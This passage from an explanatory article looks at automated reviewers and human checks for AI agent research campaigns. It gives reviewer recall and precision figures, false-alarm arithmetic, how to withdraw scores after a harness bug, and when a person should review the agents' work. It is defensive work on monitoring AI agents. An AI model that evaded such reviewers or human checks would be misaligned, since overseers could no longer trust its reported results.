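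Automated reviewers have improved quickly. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, tested them on economics papers that estimate the effects of policies such as taxes and subsidies. The benchmark uses a list of error types called CRED (Classification of Research Errors and Defects) and measures *recall*, the share of errors that a reviewer finds:

| Time | Recall of the best models |
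|---|---|
| Early 2025 | About 30% |
| February 2026 | About 83% |
| July 2026 | 99% |

Codex 5.6 Sol's 99% recall applies to papers with a single error. Recall falls when a paper contains several errors, and an experiment can also contain several, such as a leaked feature and a badly recorded score. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott tested *precision*, the share of alarms that are correct, with an earlier model, Codex 5.5 high, so the 99% recall has no matching precision figure.

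The 99% may not carry over to AlphaLab, because the benchmark covers one field and only the types of error on its list, and machine-learning code can fail in other ways. The trend still matters because it suggests that a 2025 result such as Luo and colleagues' is weak evidence about the best reviewers available now. Cost is also less of an obstacle, since the lowest cost of reaching 50% recall fell about 90-fold in a year.

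### False alarms

Even a good reviewer's alarms are often false when errors are rare. Suppose 10 of 100 experiments contain an error, and a reviewer flags 90% of the faulty experiments and 10% of the sound ones. It flags 9 faulty experiments and 9 sound ones, so half of its alarms are false.

In general, if a share *p* of experiments contain an error, the reviewer's recall is *r* and it flags a share *f* of sound experiments, its precision is

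*rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

In this example, raising recall from 90% to 99% would increase precision only from 50% to 52%, with 9.9 correct alarms for every 9 false ones. Keeping recall at 90% and reducing the false-alarm rate from 10% to 1% would increase precision to 91%. With the rates that Luo and colleagues measured for a reviewer given code and logs, only about 22% of alarms would be correct. Recall alone is therefore a poor guide to how much work a reviewer will create.

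Precision also depends on which experiments the reviewer checks. With the original rates of 90% and 10%:

| Share of checked experiments with an error | Correct alarms per 100 | False alarms per 100 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.8 | 9.8 | 16% |
| 10% | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| 50% | 45 | 5 | 90% |

Reviewers have good reason to start at the top of the leaderboard. Inflated scores are more common there, so an error they flag is more likely to be real than one flagged in a random sample.

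Acting only when two reviewers both raise an alarm can also help. If their mistakes were independent, the false-alarm rate would fall from 10% to 1% and precision would rise to 90%, but recall would fall from 90% to 81%. Reviewers built on the same model often miss the same things, though, and Maier reports such shared blind spots among the 936 agents. A null test or a sealed score is a better second check because it doesn't depend on how a language model reads the code.

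Many false alarms are acceptable if an alarm only quarantines the experiment and triggers a quick test. If every alarm permanently removed an experiment, the example reviewer would discard as many sound experiments as faulty ones.

### Withdrawing affected results

Suppose that someone finds a bug in the harness at experiment 30. The system should stop recording scores, correct the bug and repeat the tests of the harness. It should also take the scores of experiments 1 to 29 off the leaderboard but keep them on record, together with the version of the harness that produced them. How much work it has to repeat depends on the bug:

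| Bug | What is still usable | What to do with experiments 1 to 29 |
|---|---|---|
| The metric is wrong by a known factor | The scores | Multiply them by the correction |
| The metric is wrong in another way | The saved predictions | Calculate the scores again |
| The models made predictions for the wrong test period | The trained models | Make new predictions and score them |
| Test data leaked into training | The code for the models | Correct the data and train again |

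If the harness left out the conversion from nats to bits, for example, multiplying every score by 1.443 would correct the results. A leak into training is the hardest error to correct, because saved predictions from a model that has seen the answers are useless.

Suppose the bug is in the metric and 20 of the 29 experiments saved their predictions. The system can rescore those 20 almost immediately and has to rerun only nine. In AlphaLab's language-model task, each experiment trains for 20 minutes on one GPU, so nine reruns take three GPU-hours. Hogan and colleagues estimate rental costs of $2 to $3 per GPU-hour, so the reruns would cost $6 to $9. Rerunning all 29 would take just under ten GPU-hours and cost up to $29. The Workers have already written the code, so most of the language model fees aren't charged again.

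After correcting false scores on the leaderboard, the system also has to withdraw every lesson in the playbook that relied on them, which is easy only if each entry lists its experiments. Some of AlphaLab's entries did this. For example, an entry in GPT-5.2's language-model playbook listed experiment 14 as the source for its best design. Other AlphaLab entries, such as "TCN is not competitive", didn't list their experiments.

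If the entries don't list their sources, it is safest to withdraw every lesson about which models perform best. Lessons about crashes can stay, because a note that PyTorch has removed an option or that a batch size doesn't fit into memory is true whatever the metric was. The Strategist can then write new lessons from the corrected scores. Workers should no longer see the withdrawn entries, since leaving them in place and adding a correction further down the page would give workers two conflicting instructions.

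Some effects of the error remain after rescoring. If a leak made TFT look best after ten experiments, the Strategist may have devoted the next 19 to it. Rescoring corrects the scores of those 19 experiments but provides no results for the models the Strategist never tried. The Strategist should therefore review the experiments it cancelled because of the false lesson and use part of the remaining budget for them. AlphaLab would also have to recalculate how many experiments have passed without a new best score, or it might stop the campaign too early.

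When an error is in a single experiment rather than in the harness, other Workers may still have copied the faulty code. If experiment 12 used a leaked feature, someone has to check every later experiment for the same feature and quarantine any that use it.

### When a person should check

Hogan and colleagues suggest, from experience, a brief human check every 15 to 20 experiments to catch strategic failures, such as settling on one type of model too early. AlphaLab's dashboard suits this purpose because it shows the leaderboard, the workspace files and the agents' actions. A person can quickly notice, for example, that the last ten experiments all used TFT.

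A leaked feature is much harder to notice than a crash, because the resulting score looks like any other good score. To find evaluation errors, the person needs the code that prepares the leading model's data, the results of its null test and its score on sealed data. They also need the list of quarantined experiments, so that they can recover any correct result that was quarantined by mistake.

A check every 15 to 20 experiments means two or three in a campaign of 50. AlphaLab instructs the Strategist to explore freely while more than 20 experiments remain and then to concentrate on promising directions. One check should come shortly before experiment 30, while a correction can still change which directions look promising. But a fixed schedule can be too slow. In the Opus traffic campaign, the Strategist settled on TFT after about ten experiments. It would be better to have a person check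 whenever the Strategist starts to concentrate on one type of model, or when a new best score is suspiciously good.

People can't check everything that such systems produce. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes agents that wrote research notes, paper-length drafts and formal proofs in several fields within weeks. The researchers who ran them estimate that a full review would take months. In an AlphaLab campaign, 50 experiments would involve 10,000 to 20,000 lines of code. The top three would involve 600 to 1,200 lines, which one person could read carefully before the Strategist builds on those experiments' scores.
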